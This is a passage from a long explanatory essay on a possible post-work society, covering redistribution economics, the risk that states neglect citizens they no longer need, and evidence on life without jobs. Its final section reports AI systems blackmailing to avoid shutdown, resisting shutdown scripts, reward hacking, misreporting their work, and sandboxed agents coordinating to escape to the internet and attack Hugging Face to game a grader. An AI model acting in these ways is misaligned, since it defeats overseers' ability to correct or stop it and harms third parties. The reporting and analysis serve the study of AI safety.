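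| | Before | Output up 16% | Output ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income per person | $80,000 | $92,800 | $800,000 |
| Capital share | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Capital income per person | $32,000 | $37,120 | $720,000 |
| Payment at a 25% tax | $8,000 | $9,280 | $180,000 |

The pharmacist needed about $25,000 from elsewhere before she could comfortably give up her job. After the modest rise, the state would have to take about 67 percent of all capital income to pay everyone that much. After the tenfold rise, it would have to take only 3.5 percent. Redistribution could fund a leisure society quite easily if machines made the economy many times larger, but it would require very heavy taxes if they made it only somewhat larger.

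The example makes the policy look better by assuming that the tax doesn't reduce output and that $25,000 buys as much as before, although rents might rise a great deal. It also assumes that governments can give away all the revenue, when they already have other uses for it. Dynan and colleagues start from a projection in which American federal debt rises from 101 to 175 percent of GDP over three decades. The extra growth in their mild scenario would prevent only about half of that increase.

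They also examine a harsher case in which 6 percent of workers lose their place in the economy and all the gains go to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. They mention, but don't analyse, a more pleasant case in which AI makes workers more productive, incomes keep their present distribution and many people choose to work less. The government would then have little to do, because workers would fund their leisure from their own wages. This is roughly what Keynes had in mind, and it requires employers to still need workers.

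### What AI companies propose

Some of the most detailed proposals come from the companies that would make the machines. In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper that called for a public wealth fund and higher taxes on capital gains at the top. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the paper also suggested trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, which would become permanent if productivity held up. OpenAI admitted that the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", but it did not say who would finance the fund. Nicastro doubts that the state should manage such a fund, citing the $1.48 trillion of debt in American state and local pension plans.

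Anthropic says taxes on compute and tokens deserve serious study, even though they would reduce its revenue. For extreme unemployment, Amodei suggests public funds and ways of sharing company equity, in addition to the basic income he had already suggested. He cautions that the right answers are less certain in such unfamiliar conditions.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), written for the AI developer Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, rates eleven policies on four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. Rating agency separately from welfare is useful because a generous payment could keep people comfortable while giving them no influence over whether it continued.

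A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures with an automated method that uses several agents. It favours a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income is below a certain level and reduces the payment as they earn more. This costs less at first than sending everyone a cheque. But if nearly everyone's wages fell to nothing, nearly everyone would receive the full payment, much as they would under a basic income. The paper's preference is an informed opinion, since no economy of this kind exists to test it on.

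AI companies would pay some of these taxes, which makes their support for the taxes more credible. But they could also benefit from a public fund invested heavily in AI shares, because it would give every voter a reason to want AI companies to grow and might weaken support for any law that slowed them down.

### Why would a state look after people it didn't need?

All of these payments depend on a government continuing to make them. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a common worry about this. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed workers who could read and who lived close together in cities. Such workers could also organise and do harm by striking, but workers would lose that power if machines did all the work.

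*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this with the "resource curse" of some oil-rich countries. A government that depends on taxes from wages and businesses has a selfish reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts, since they make people more productive, but one that depends on oil revenue has much less reason to. Drago and Laine fear that AI could put every government in the oil state's position, and that large companies would likewise stop investing in people. They assume only that institutions tend to neglect what they don't need, not that anyone in power is cruel.

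Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025. They think economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need customers and staff, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Each decision to replace some of these people with AI can be sensible. A ministry that automates its benefits office saves money, and a firm that keeps its human managers may lose business to a rival that doesn't. After enough such decisions, few people's refusal to cooperate would still matter.

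The losses could also reinforce one another. Whoever controls the machine economy can influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for everyone else to regain a share of it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become practically irreversible. It could happen without machines rebelling and suddenly taking control, and there might never be a moment when people clearly should have stopped.

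Growiec and colleagues model possible later stages in which AI systems come to manage their own earnings, perhaps because companies let them do so to gain market share, and reinvest the money in more chips and robots. People keep their property, but their part of the economy stagnates while the machine economy booms. Inequality among people might even fall. In the equations, a country's citizens fare the same whether the profits they don't receive go to foreign shareholders or to AI systems.

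### Do oil states support the argument?

The resource curse is the part of the argument that researchers can check against history, and the evidence is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for them to become more authoritarian as their resource income grew. Some oil states are probably autocratic for reasons that have little to do with oil.

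Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was already a well-run democracy when companies struck oil there in 1969, and it put much of the oil money into a public fund. But Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so the state has never been able to do without them.

The small Gulf monarchies come closer, because oil and gas revenue gives their citizens some of what machines would give everyone in a leisure society. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and migrants do most of the work. Citizens pay no income tax, get free schooling and health care, and often have well-paid government jobs.

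These countries count against the simplest version of the intelligence curse. Their citizens live well although the economy could manage without most of their labour. Migrants do work the economy relies on, but they can't vote and may lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs. How well people are treated therefore depends heavily on whether the state counts them as members, and not only on whether the economy needs their labour.

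Kuwait's citizens have high incomes but less security. Kuwait had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf until the emir suspended it in May 2024. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, on which many state benefits depend. Kuwaitis lived comfortably but had little power and few ways to resist.

Gulf rulers share oil money partly out of custom and partly because they fear unrest. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion in new spending. Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, officially to celebrate national anniversaries. Rulers fear a revolt largely because soldiers and police officers may refuse to fire on crowds. A ruler with automated police might not face that risk, and would then have less reason to buy people off. Oil never gave any government that advantage,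 so AI could be worse for citizens than oil has been.

A more ordinary risk is that politicians could cut the payments people receive. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and politicians have argued about its size ever since. Voters have kept the dividend but have not been able to protect the amount, even though Alaska still needs their labour.

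### What could keep citizens in charge?

Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Taxes also fund the courts that punish tax evaders, including rich ones, so the system partly enforces itself. *Life after Work*, an essay by Mechanize, takes a similarly hopeful view of people living on investments and government payments instead of wages. Mechanize sells tools for training AI systems to do people's jobs, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

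Pensions are encouraging evidence, but most workers who pay for them expect to receive one themselves and have parents who already do. The owners of an automated economy would not expect to join the people they supported. Pensioners can still outvote the people who pay for them, and the recipients of a machine dividend would be an even larger majority. Their votes would protect them as long as elections decided who governed and officials obeyed the winners.

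A constitution could fix the dividend as a share of capital income, so that a government would need more than an ordinary majority to cut it. This would have helped in Alaska, where the dispute is about money, but much less in Kuwait, where the emir suspended parts of the constitution.

Broad ownership gives people a claim that doesn't depend on each year's budget. Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by how much control over companies each one gives citizens. With a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by electing politicians who regulate and tax them. A public fund also makes the state a shareholder, and the state keeps its rights if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives shareholder votes directly to citizens, though a democratic fund voting as one large shareholder might achieve more than millions of small ones.

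People could use a basic income to buy shares, and Trammell and Ho see value in letting them choose. But many might save too little because they were used to relying on wages or trusted the state to keep paying. Widespread ownership may also protect people who own nothing by making it harder for a few owners to dominate politics.

The most extreme option Trammell and Ho imagine is giving each citizen a "kill switch" for some valuable piece of equipment. Switching the equipment off would take the place of going on strike. They admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but it shows that shareholders lack a way to apply pressure themselves, as striking workers do by staying at home. A shareholder who loses a dispute has to ask a court for help.

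AI could also strengthen citizens directly. An assistant that reads every bill and budget could tell the pharmacist which politician had voted to cut her dividend, and could help her organise with others or take the government to court. Drago and Laine want developers to spread AI that makes individuals more capable, and they also want stronger democratic institutions. But a company controls any assistant that runs in its data centre, and her complaint may be against that company. She would need to be able to switch providers or run the assistant on her own equipment.

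These protections are easier to win while employers still need people. Trammell and Ho warn that fewer options may be politically feasible later. Workers who can still strike could demand a permanent share of the machines in return for helping to install them, but once replaced, they would have to rely on their votes and the owners' goodwill.

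## Would a life without necessary work be good?

If the pharmacist's dividend is secure, she never has to work again. Whether she would live well depends partly on whether people can live well without jobs, which researchers can study because many people already have none. It also depends on how much the machines can do. If they eventually do everything better than she does, even her hobbies and her help at home become unnecessary. Nobody has ever lived like that, so we can judge such a life only by argument.

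### A village with nothing to do

The best-known study of people without work took place in Marienthal, a village of 1,486 people near Vienna whose textile factory shut down in 1929 and 1930. Socialists at the time disagreed about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary, and Marcus, in *Austria*, reports that the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested studying the village to settle the question. Researchers from Vienna spent about 120 working days there, finishing in May 1932. They gave out clothes, ran free medical consultations and taught dressmaking, so that each researcher helped the village as well as studying it. They also collected life histories, records of meals and 80 time sheets on which villagers recorded how they had spent a day.

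In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel call the villagers' free time "a tragic gift". Workers had fought for decades for more leisure, but the men of Marienthal did less with theirs than when they had jobs. People borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of their clubs. The researchers classed 23 percent of families as unbroken, 70 percent as resigned and 7 percent as broken by despair or apathy.

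From a window, the researchers also watched 100 people walk down the main street. Of the 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice on the way, but only 5 of the 32 women did. Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but running their households still filled their days. Other people still needed them to cook dinner, and this evidently kept them going even without a wage.

The villagers had lost their income along with their work, and Oeser notes in a 1939 account of the study that their health had got much worse. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, while broken families had 19 to 25. Nearly every family had lost its work, so this difference suggests that poverty did much of the damage. Some of the most energetic villagers had emigrated before the researchers arrived, which would make the rest look more resigned. Marienthal is strong evidence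 that poor people with nothing to do can lose heart, but it is a bad model for a leisure society because the villagers couldn't afford shoes for their children.

### What the unemployed lose

Later research covers far more people. In 2009, the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34 percent of unemployed people, compared with 16 percent of people with jobs. The average gap in distress was about half a standard deviation, a moderately large effect. Studies that follow people over time find that distress rises after they lose a job and falls when they find another, so even if distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs, that can't explain the whole gap.

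Lost income doesn't explain most of the harm of unemployment either. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men from year to year in the 1980s and found that unemployment reduced their satisfaction with life much more than the drop in income could explain. Some of the remaining harm seems to come from shame. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported in 2014 that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although they still had no job. The most likely reason is that nobody expects a pensioner to have one. If so, part of the harm of unemployment would disappear in a society where nobody was expected to work.

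A recent experiment suggests that activity matters as well as respect. From 2020 to 2024, the public employment service offered a job to everyone in the municipality that includes Marienthal who had been out of work for at least nine months. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) paired similar participants and randomly assigned one of each pair to start four months later. While the later group was still waiting, those who had started had more structure in their day, more social contact, a stronger sense of shared purpose and more recognition from others. On scales from 0 to 1, the effects on the main outcomes ranged from about 0.1 to 0.65.

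The first cohort had only 62 people, all from one place. Their incomes also rose, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the work from those of the money. But money alone seems unlikely to give people a timetable. Most participants joined a social enterprise that carried out projects for the municipality, in jobs the organisers had fitted to each person. The Austrian economy had been managing without this work. The results suggest that people can get many of the benefits of a job from work the economy could do without, provided somebody wants it done, though Kasy and Lehner didn't set out to test this.

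### People who can afford to stop

Retired people come closer to the pharmacist's situation because they have an income and nobody blames them for not working. But people often retire because they are ill, which makes retirement look worse for them than it is. To correct for this, the economists Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov (2018) used the ages at which Americans qualify for pensions, and found that retirement improved both health and life satisfaction. Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein (2012) found less benefit in Germany. People who had chosen to retire were happier with their free time but less happy with their income, and about as satisfied overall as before, while those forced to retire by circumstances were less satisfied.

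Most people seem able to live well without a job if they have chosen to stop working and can afford it. But pensioners have a career to look back on, and most of their friends have stopped working too, so we can learn little from their contentment about how a 25-year-old would manage with fifty years of leisure ahead of her.

Lottery winners can be any age, and chance decides who they are. In 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a survey of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Each $100,000 won had raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the gain did not fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. An earlier study of Swedish winners by the same three economists and Matthew Notowidigdo found that winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1 percent of the prize, or roughly $5,000 for someone who won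 $500,000. These studies are good evidence that unearned money doesn't ruin people, but they show little about life without a job because most winners kept working. Winners also live among people who still work. If the pharmacist won the lottery, her friends would still be busy on a Tuesday afternoon, but in a leisure society they would be free too.

Trials of regular cash payments involve smaller sums but allow clear comparisons. In an American study that the research organisation OpenResearch published in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Those who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the others and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. They felt less stressed in the first year, but not by the second.

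Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and let them keep the money if they found work. Recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group, and worked slightly more. But only about a third of recipients answered the survey, and a smaller share of the control group did, so the happier recipients may have been more likely to reply. In a German trial, about 120 people living alone received €1,200 a month for three years. They became more satisfied with life and worked as many hours as people who had received nothing.

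Everyone in these trials knew the payments would end, so it was unwise to give up a good job. The results therefore can't show what people would do with an income for life.

The change might also be harder on people who like their jobs. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares estimates of which jobs machines could take over with surveys of how satisfying and meaningful people find those jobs. In 2013, the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be the ones people liked least. By 2023 this was no longer true, because language models can also do some of the work of teachers and therapists. Exposure doesn't mean a job will disappear, but a leisure society would take away some work that people would miss.

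### When machines do everything better

Bostrom considers joblessness the easier problem and calls it "shallow redundancy". People without jobs can still get fit, learn languages and look after one another. He proposes a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy things like art, nature, sport and conversation. He told the Independent in Cuthbertson's interview, *AI and the meaning of life*, this would mean changing the entire school curriculum, which now prepares children to be useful.

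"Deep redundancy" comes with the post-instrumental condition, when even these efforts are unnecessary. Bostrom goes through activities one by one and asks what people get out of each. The pharmacist no longer needs to exercise to stay fit, or to study Italian if a machine can edit the language into her brain. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* explains that many activities people think they value for their own sake also have a practical side, and lose some of their appeal without it.

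Some activities would lose their point much later than others. To teach someone Italian by altering her brain, a machine would have to read the state of perhaps trillions of connections, work out what they encode and change them without damaging her memories or personality. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom calls this a task for mature superintelligence and says that until then the best way to learn is still by reading, thinking and talking. A society could therefore go a long time without jobs before studying became pointless.

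Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. People have always had to do things like earn the rent and brush their teeth, and he asks whether they would turn into "contented pleasure blobs" without any such demands.

In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, he starts with pleasure and adds to it. He thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. Future pleasures could be harmless and far greater than any drug provides. They could also come with rich experience, such as delight in a piece of music or a mathematical proof that nobody today could appreciate.

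So far the person has only been a spectator, so Bostrom adds "artificial purpose", which people already get from games. A golfer wants to get a ball into 18 holes, but only by hitting it with a club. Using the club is part of her goal, so a machine that dropped the ball into each hole would not help her. People in utopia could likewise choose goals they could reach only by their own efforts.

Other people can supply purposes too. If a friend wants the pharmacist to speak at his wedding, a better speech by a machine won't do, because he wants to hear what she has to say. Similarly, if robots performed a family's rituals, even perfectly, the family would not be keeping up its tradition. Bostrom also believes that people overlook "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, while there is suffering to relieve.

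### Raising a child

A parent who refuses help may make things worse for the child, unlike a golfer, who makes things harder only for herself. Bostrom writes that once a superintelligent machine can be a perfect substitute parent, people might be "slightly harming" their children whenever they do some of the parenting themselves.

If the pharmacist insists on teaching her son algebra because it makes her feel needed, even though the machine teaches it better, she is putting her own sense of purpose above his education. The same goes for choosing his medicine. The result matters most in these tasks, so she should probably leave them to the machine.

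But her son may also want her to come and hear him play at the school concert. If a robot that looked and behaved exactly like her sat in her seat, he might not notice, yet most people would feel that he had lost something. Bostrom makes much the same point to Bi, saying that continuing a relationship between two particular people is valuable in itself, and that replacing one of them would destroy that value even if nobody could tell the difference.

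This is convincing for a relationship that already exists, but a newborn doesn't have one yet. If a machine raised the boy from birth, he might want the machine at his concert. His mother would have to justify raising him herself, knowing that he would do slightly better if the machine did it. She could point out that parents today don't give their babies to the most capable couple in town, and hardly anyone thinks they should. People accept that a child may lose a little by growing up with his own family, but they would not accept a large loss, so she would still need the machine to watch for signs of serious illness.

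People would therefore still be parents in Bostrom's utopia, but they would have less to do. The writer Calum Chace notes that if people lived for a very long time, raising children would also take up too little of their lives to give purpose to the whole.

### Is chosen difficulty only a pretence?

If no work were necessary, much of what people could still do would require them to refuse help from machines. This can seem absurd, because they seem to be pretending that the work is necessary. A climber would risk frostbite on Everest when a machine could put her on the summit, and a pianist would practise a passage for months when she could have the skill by morning.

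Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* replies that everyone already understands that taking a helicopter up Everest would be cheating. The philosopher Bernard Suits explained why in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A runner could reach the finishing line sooner by cutting across the grass, but she accepts a rule against it because without the rule there would be no race. She knows she doesn't need to be on the other side of the field, so she isn't pretending. The difficulty is also real, because a pianist who chooses to learn a passage by practising still can't choose whether her fingers manage it.

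Suits imagined a utopia in which machines provide everything and people already know all there is to know. A man who builds a house there is really playing a game, since he could have had one immediately. Suits concluded that games would be all that was left to do, and that this made them the ideal of existence. If people work so that they can later do what they enjoy for its own sake, then a life of games is the purpose of their work. But Suits's hero, the Grasshopper, fears that many people would find such a life worthless and would have to persuade themselves that the houses they built were useful.

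Some evidence suggests that people still enjoy games that machines play better. People still play chess, as Korinek and Juelfs noted, and The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* cites a forecast that revenue from e-sports, in which computers can easily beat people, will grow by about 20 percent a year and reach nearly $11 billion by 2032. But people now enjoy games alongside the rest of their lives. Professionals earn a living from their matches, and amateurs may have families that depend on them, so this evidence doesn't show whether games would be enough if there were nothing else.

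Astral Codex Ten also doubts that sport would stay exciting. If scientists could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift next year, the competition would hold little suspense. Even if the competitors refused the machine's help, they and everyone watching would also have to refuse its knowledge to keep the suspense.

People can still build skills and achieve real things by choosing difficult activities, but danger is harder to preserve. Some climbers may feel that Everest counts only if they could die there, and they couldn't if a machine would rescue them. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without such machines. But suppose a climber in one of these zones falls into a crevasse and begs for help. If rescuers come, the danger was never quite real, and if they don't, she dies because of a choice she now regrets. A society can't easily preserve real danger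 unless it is willing to let some people die.

### Does it matter whether anyone needs you?

Even a real achievement may make no difference to the world. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the legal philosopher John Danaher welcomes the loss of jobs, because he thinks employers have too much power over workers and work takes up too much of life. But he is less happy about automation outside work. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes his "severance problem", in which automation cuts the connection between what people do and whether the world gets better. For example, the pharmacist may play the piano beautifully, but the world would have as much beautiful music without her.

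Danaher also worries about autonomy. If a system that people don't understand steers them towards one hobby and away from another, they may not really have chosen the life they lead. Autonomy matters more in games than in jobs, because a game's difficulty is worth little unless the player chose it.

Danaher considers two responses. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with machines to keep up with them and stay useful. In a "virtual utopia", people stop trying to be useful and devote themselves to games, crafts and communities with their own rules. He prefers the virtual one, partly because cyborgs might still have to compete as workers do now. A village chess club would count as part of it, so people wouldn't all have to live inside a computer. The virtual utopia doesn't solve the severance problem, but Danaher argues that people can still develop skill, friendship and good character within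 such pursuits, and that these make a life go well even if the world doesn't need them.

Bostrom gives a similar reply to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's view that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. He accepts that people in utopia would fail this test, but asks why loving and appreciating what is good shouldn't be enough. In a 2024 review of Bostrom's book, Matthew Hammerton finds this worth considering but incomplete. He writes that Bostrom offers a plausible theory on which utopian lives are meaningful, but doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that great pleasure might make up for lost meaning, without saying how to weigh one against the other. This gives readers who value being useful over pleasure little reason to change their minds.

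She may have that preference partly because of where she lives. A review of Bostrom's book on the Bayesian Investor blog notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and says Bostrom should have made much more of this. People in such a culture might not miss being needed as much as a Western academic would. This weakens the assumption that everyone would find a post-instrumental life empty, though it doesn't show that these people are right.

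### Could there be too much meaning?

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) argued that people would for a long time be "drenched in meaning", to the point of exhaustion, because they would have to rebuild almost every institution, from companies and charities to universities and governments. Cowen therefore thinks people are worrying about the wrong problem. The United States needed about 40 years to make the best use of electricity. Cowen expects powerful AI to spread faster than that, but not in a year or two, because people are slow to change how they do things.

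Cowen also expects people to work harder before they work less. An 18-year-old who learns to use AI now gains an advantage in almost any job, including training horses, and one who waits until 23 will be five years behind. He foresees years of intense work followed by a long retirement, which would continue an existing trend, although economists usually assume people prefer to spread their leisure evenly over their lives. He is 64 and predicts that he will never see AI's "leisure dividend" unless AI makes his life much longer.

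Cowen also expects plenty of what Korinek and Juelfs call nostalgic jobs. A love song means more to listeners if the singer has been in love, and a country that is adopting AI may want a person to come and listen to its concerns. Bostrom makes a similar point about tasks that someone wants done by a particular person, but Cowen expects many more of them to be paid jobs.

Cowen and Bostrom mostly discuss different periods. Cowen accepts that people might spend their time playing the flute and petting sheep in some very distant future, so he doesn't show that life would be good once machines did everything better. For the years before that, he relies on history and on his impressions of ambitious people, such as a 15-year-old with terrible grades who has started a company to build AI agents.

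Cowen also tends to assume that dramatic times are meaningful ones. The people of Marienthal had lived through a world war, the fall of an empire and an economic collapse, yet most were resigned because they could do almost nothing about their situation. Rebuilding institutions gives purpose to the people who take part in it. The pharmacist may well be as busy and fulfilled as Cowen expects if she helps decide how her town will get its medicines, but she will have to find her purpose elsewhere if a company decides without her.

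## Why might such machines escape human control?

So far the pharmacist has depended on other people, such as the owners of the machines and the politicians who set her dividend. She would be in a different kind of trouble if the machines stopped answering to anyone. The usual argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. Training does not reliably give an AI system the aims its makers intend.
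2. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve once someone has switched the system off.
3. A system much more capable than its overseers could gather those resources and keep itself running.
4. By the time people noticed, they could no longer correct it.

People who find all four premises plausible can still disagree widely about the conclusion, because the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each premise a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 66 percent chance. At 50 percent each, the conclusion has about a 6 percent chance. The argument also covers only one way of losing control, since people could lose it gradually without any machine resisting them, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

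### A steward with one instruction

Suppose the pharmacist's town puts a machine steward in charge of its affairs and tells it to maximise leisure, which the council defines as hours in which people are not working. The steward automates the dullest jobs, and the residents are pleased. But the council forgot about other kinds of work. The pharmacist spends her Saturdays looking after her mother, so the steward moves her mother to a home staffed by robots. Raising a child takes years of work, so the steward makes fertility treatment hard to get. Council meetings are work too, so it ends them and makes the decisions itself. When some residents plan to switch it off, it calculates that everyone would have to go back to their jobs, so it locks the building that houses its computers.

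Every step follows from the instruction. The council could add exceptions for mothers and meetings, but it would have to list everything people care about before the steward found the next gap.

A modern chatbot would understand that the council didn't mean this, which makes the old stories about over-literal machines look dated. But a system can understand what the council meant and still not act on it, just as people who exploit a tax loophole usually understand what the tax was for.

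### Does training give machines the intended aims?

Developers give a modern AI system its aims indirectly, by rewarding some behaviour during training, and the system comes to do whatever earned the reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a boat-racing game in which the AI player learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. This is called reward hacking, and it happened here because the designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

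A machine can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a game character to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the character often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward during training, so the researchers could not have told from the training results which goal the character had learned.

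Recent systems do this in more worrying ways. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to one of its 2026 research models and found that attempts to search for hidden files or grading code had become more common during the run. Training then reinforced these attempts. Safety training can have side effects too. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

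OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively in internal tests than the model before it, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the job was finished, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

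The press accounts give no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was. OpenAI caught the problem before release, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will retrain the same base model with rewards for the correct behaviour. The trade-off Jain describes still matters a good deal for a leisure society, because a machine pharmacist has to be persistent enough to track down a missing delivery but becomes dangerous if it will do anything to find it.

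### Would a machine resist shutdown?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a goal-seeking system would try to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers took precautions. Even a machine whose only goal is to win at chess has reason to do both, because it can't play if someone turns it off and it plays better with more computers. Bostrom later called this pattern instrumental convergence, because the same means are useful for very different final goals.

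The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that self-preservation helps with many goals but doubts that much follows from this. A system can have several goals at once. If the steward cares about the residents' wishes as well as their leisure, staying on against their will would serve one goal and damage the other, so its choice depends on how it weighs them. A catastrophe would also set back most goals, so many systems would have a reason to let people stop them from causing one. The argument from self-preservation therefore needs a further assumption about what the system values and how much.

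This correction is fair. It also makes the argument depend more on training, because people can rely on the steward to give their wishes enough weight only if they know how to train it to do so.

Elliott Thornley (2024) made this worry more precise. He proved, under six assumptions about how an agent forms its preferences, that an agent will reliably stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after it has tampered with the button, and not about the tampering itself. Thorstad points out that some natural solutions to the shutdown problem reject this assumption. He also compares the agent with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to carry on working until somebody tells it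 to stop, and then prefer to stop.

Uncertainty about what people want could also lead a machine to let them switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell consider a machine that has the goal of doing what people want but is uncertain what that is. Let U be the true value of its plan to people. If the machine goes ahead, the expected value is the average of U. If it first lets people look at the plan and switch it off when U is negative, the expected value is the average of max(U, 0), which is never lower.

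Suppose the steward thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Asking first is worth 6, because the residents will stop the plan if it is bad. But this advantage disappears if the steward becomes sure it is right, and asking can be worse than going ahead if the steward thinks the residents judge badly. The result also assumes a machine whose goals already match people's, which training may fail to produce.

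### What the shutdown experiments found

In an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), Claude Opus 4 read the emails of a fictional company. It could work out from them that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had designed the story to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

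Thorstad calls a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

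The models had been told to finish the problems, though, and had not been told to allow the shutdown. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2 percent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67 percent when the researchers explained that this applied even if the task was unfinished, but it fell to 2 percent when they said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

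Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) suspected that the models were confused. When they told three leading models to allow the shutdown by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance vanished. It also vanished when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which would be unexpected if the models were trying to survive. Thorstad adds that the study used a single task in which nobody could be harmed, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model out of thirteen.

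The sceptics seem right that these experiments showed little sign of a wish to survive. Instead, the models put finishing a job ahead of an unclear request to stop. That may be easier to fix than a wish to survive, but it isn't harmless, because the machine still keeps running when someone tries to turn it off. Clear instructions also help only if somebody writes them before they are needed.

### The July 2026 intrusion

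In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

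METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

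The agents were trying to pass their test. Most already had the answers they needed, but they expected the automated grader to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for information about the grader. OpenAI's version didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

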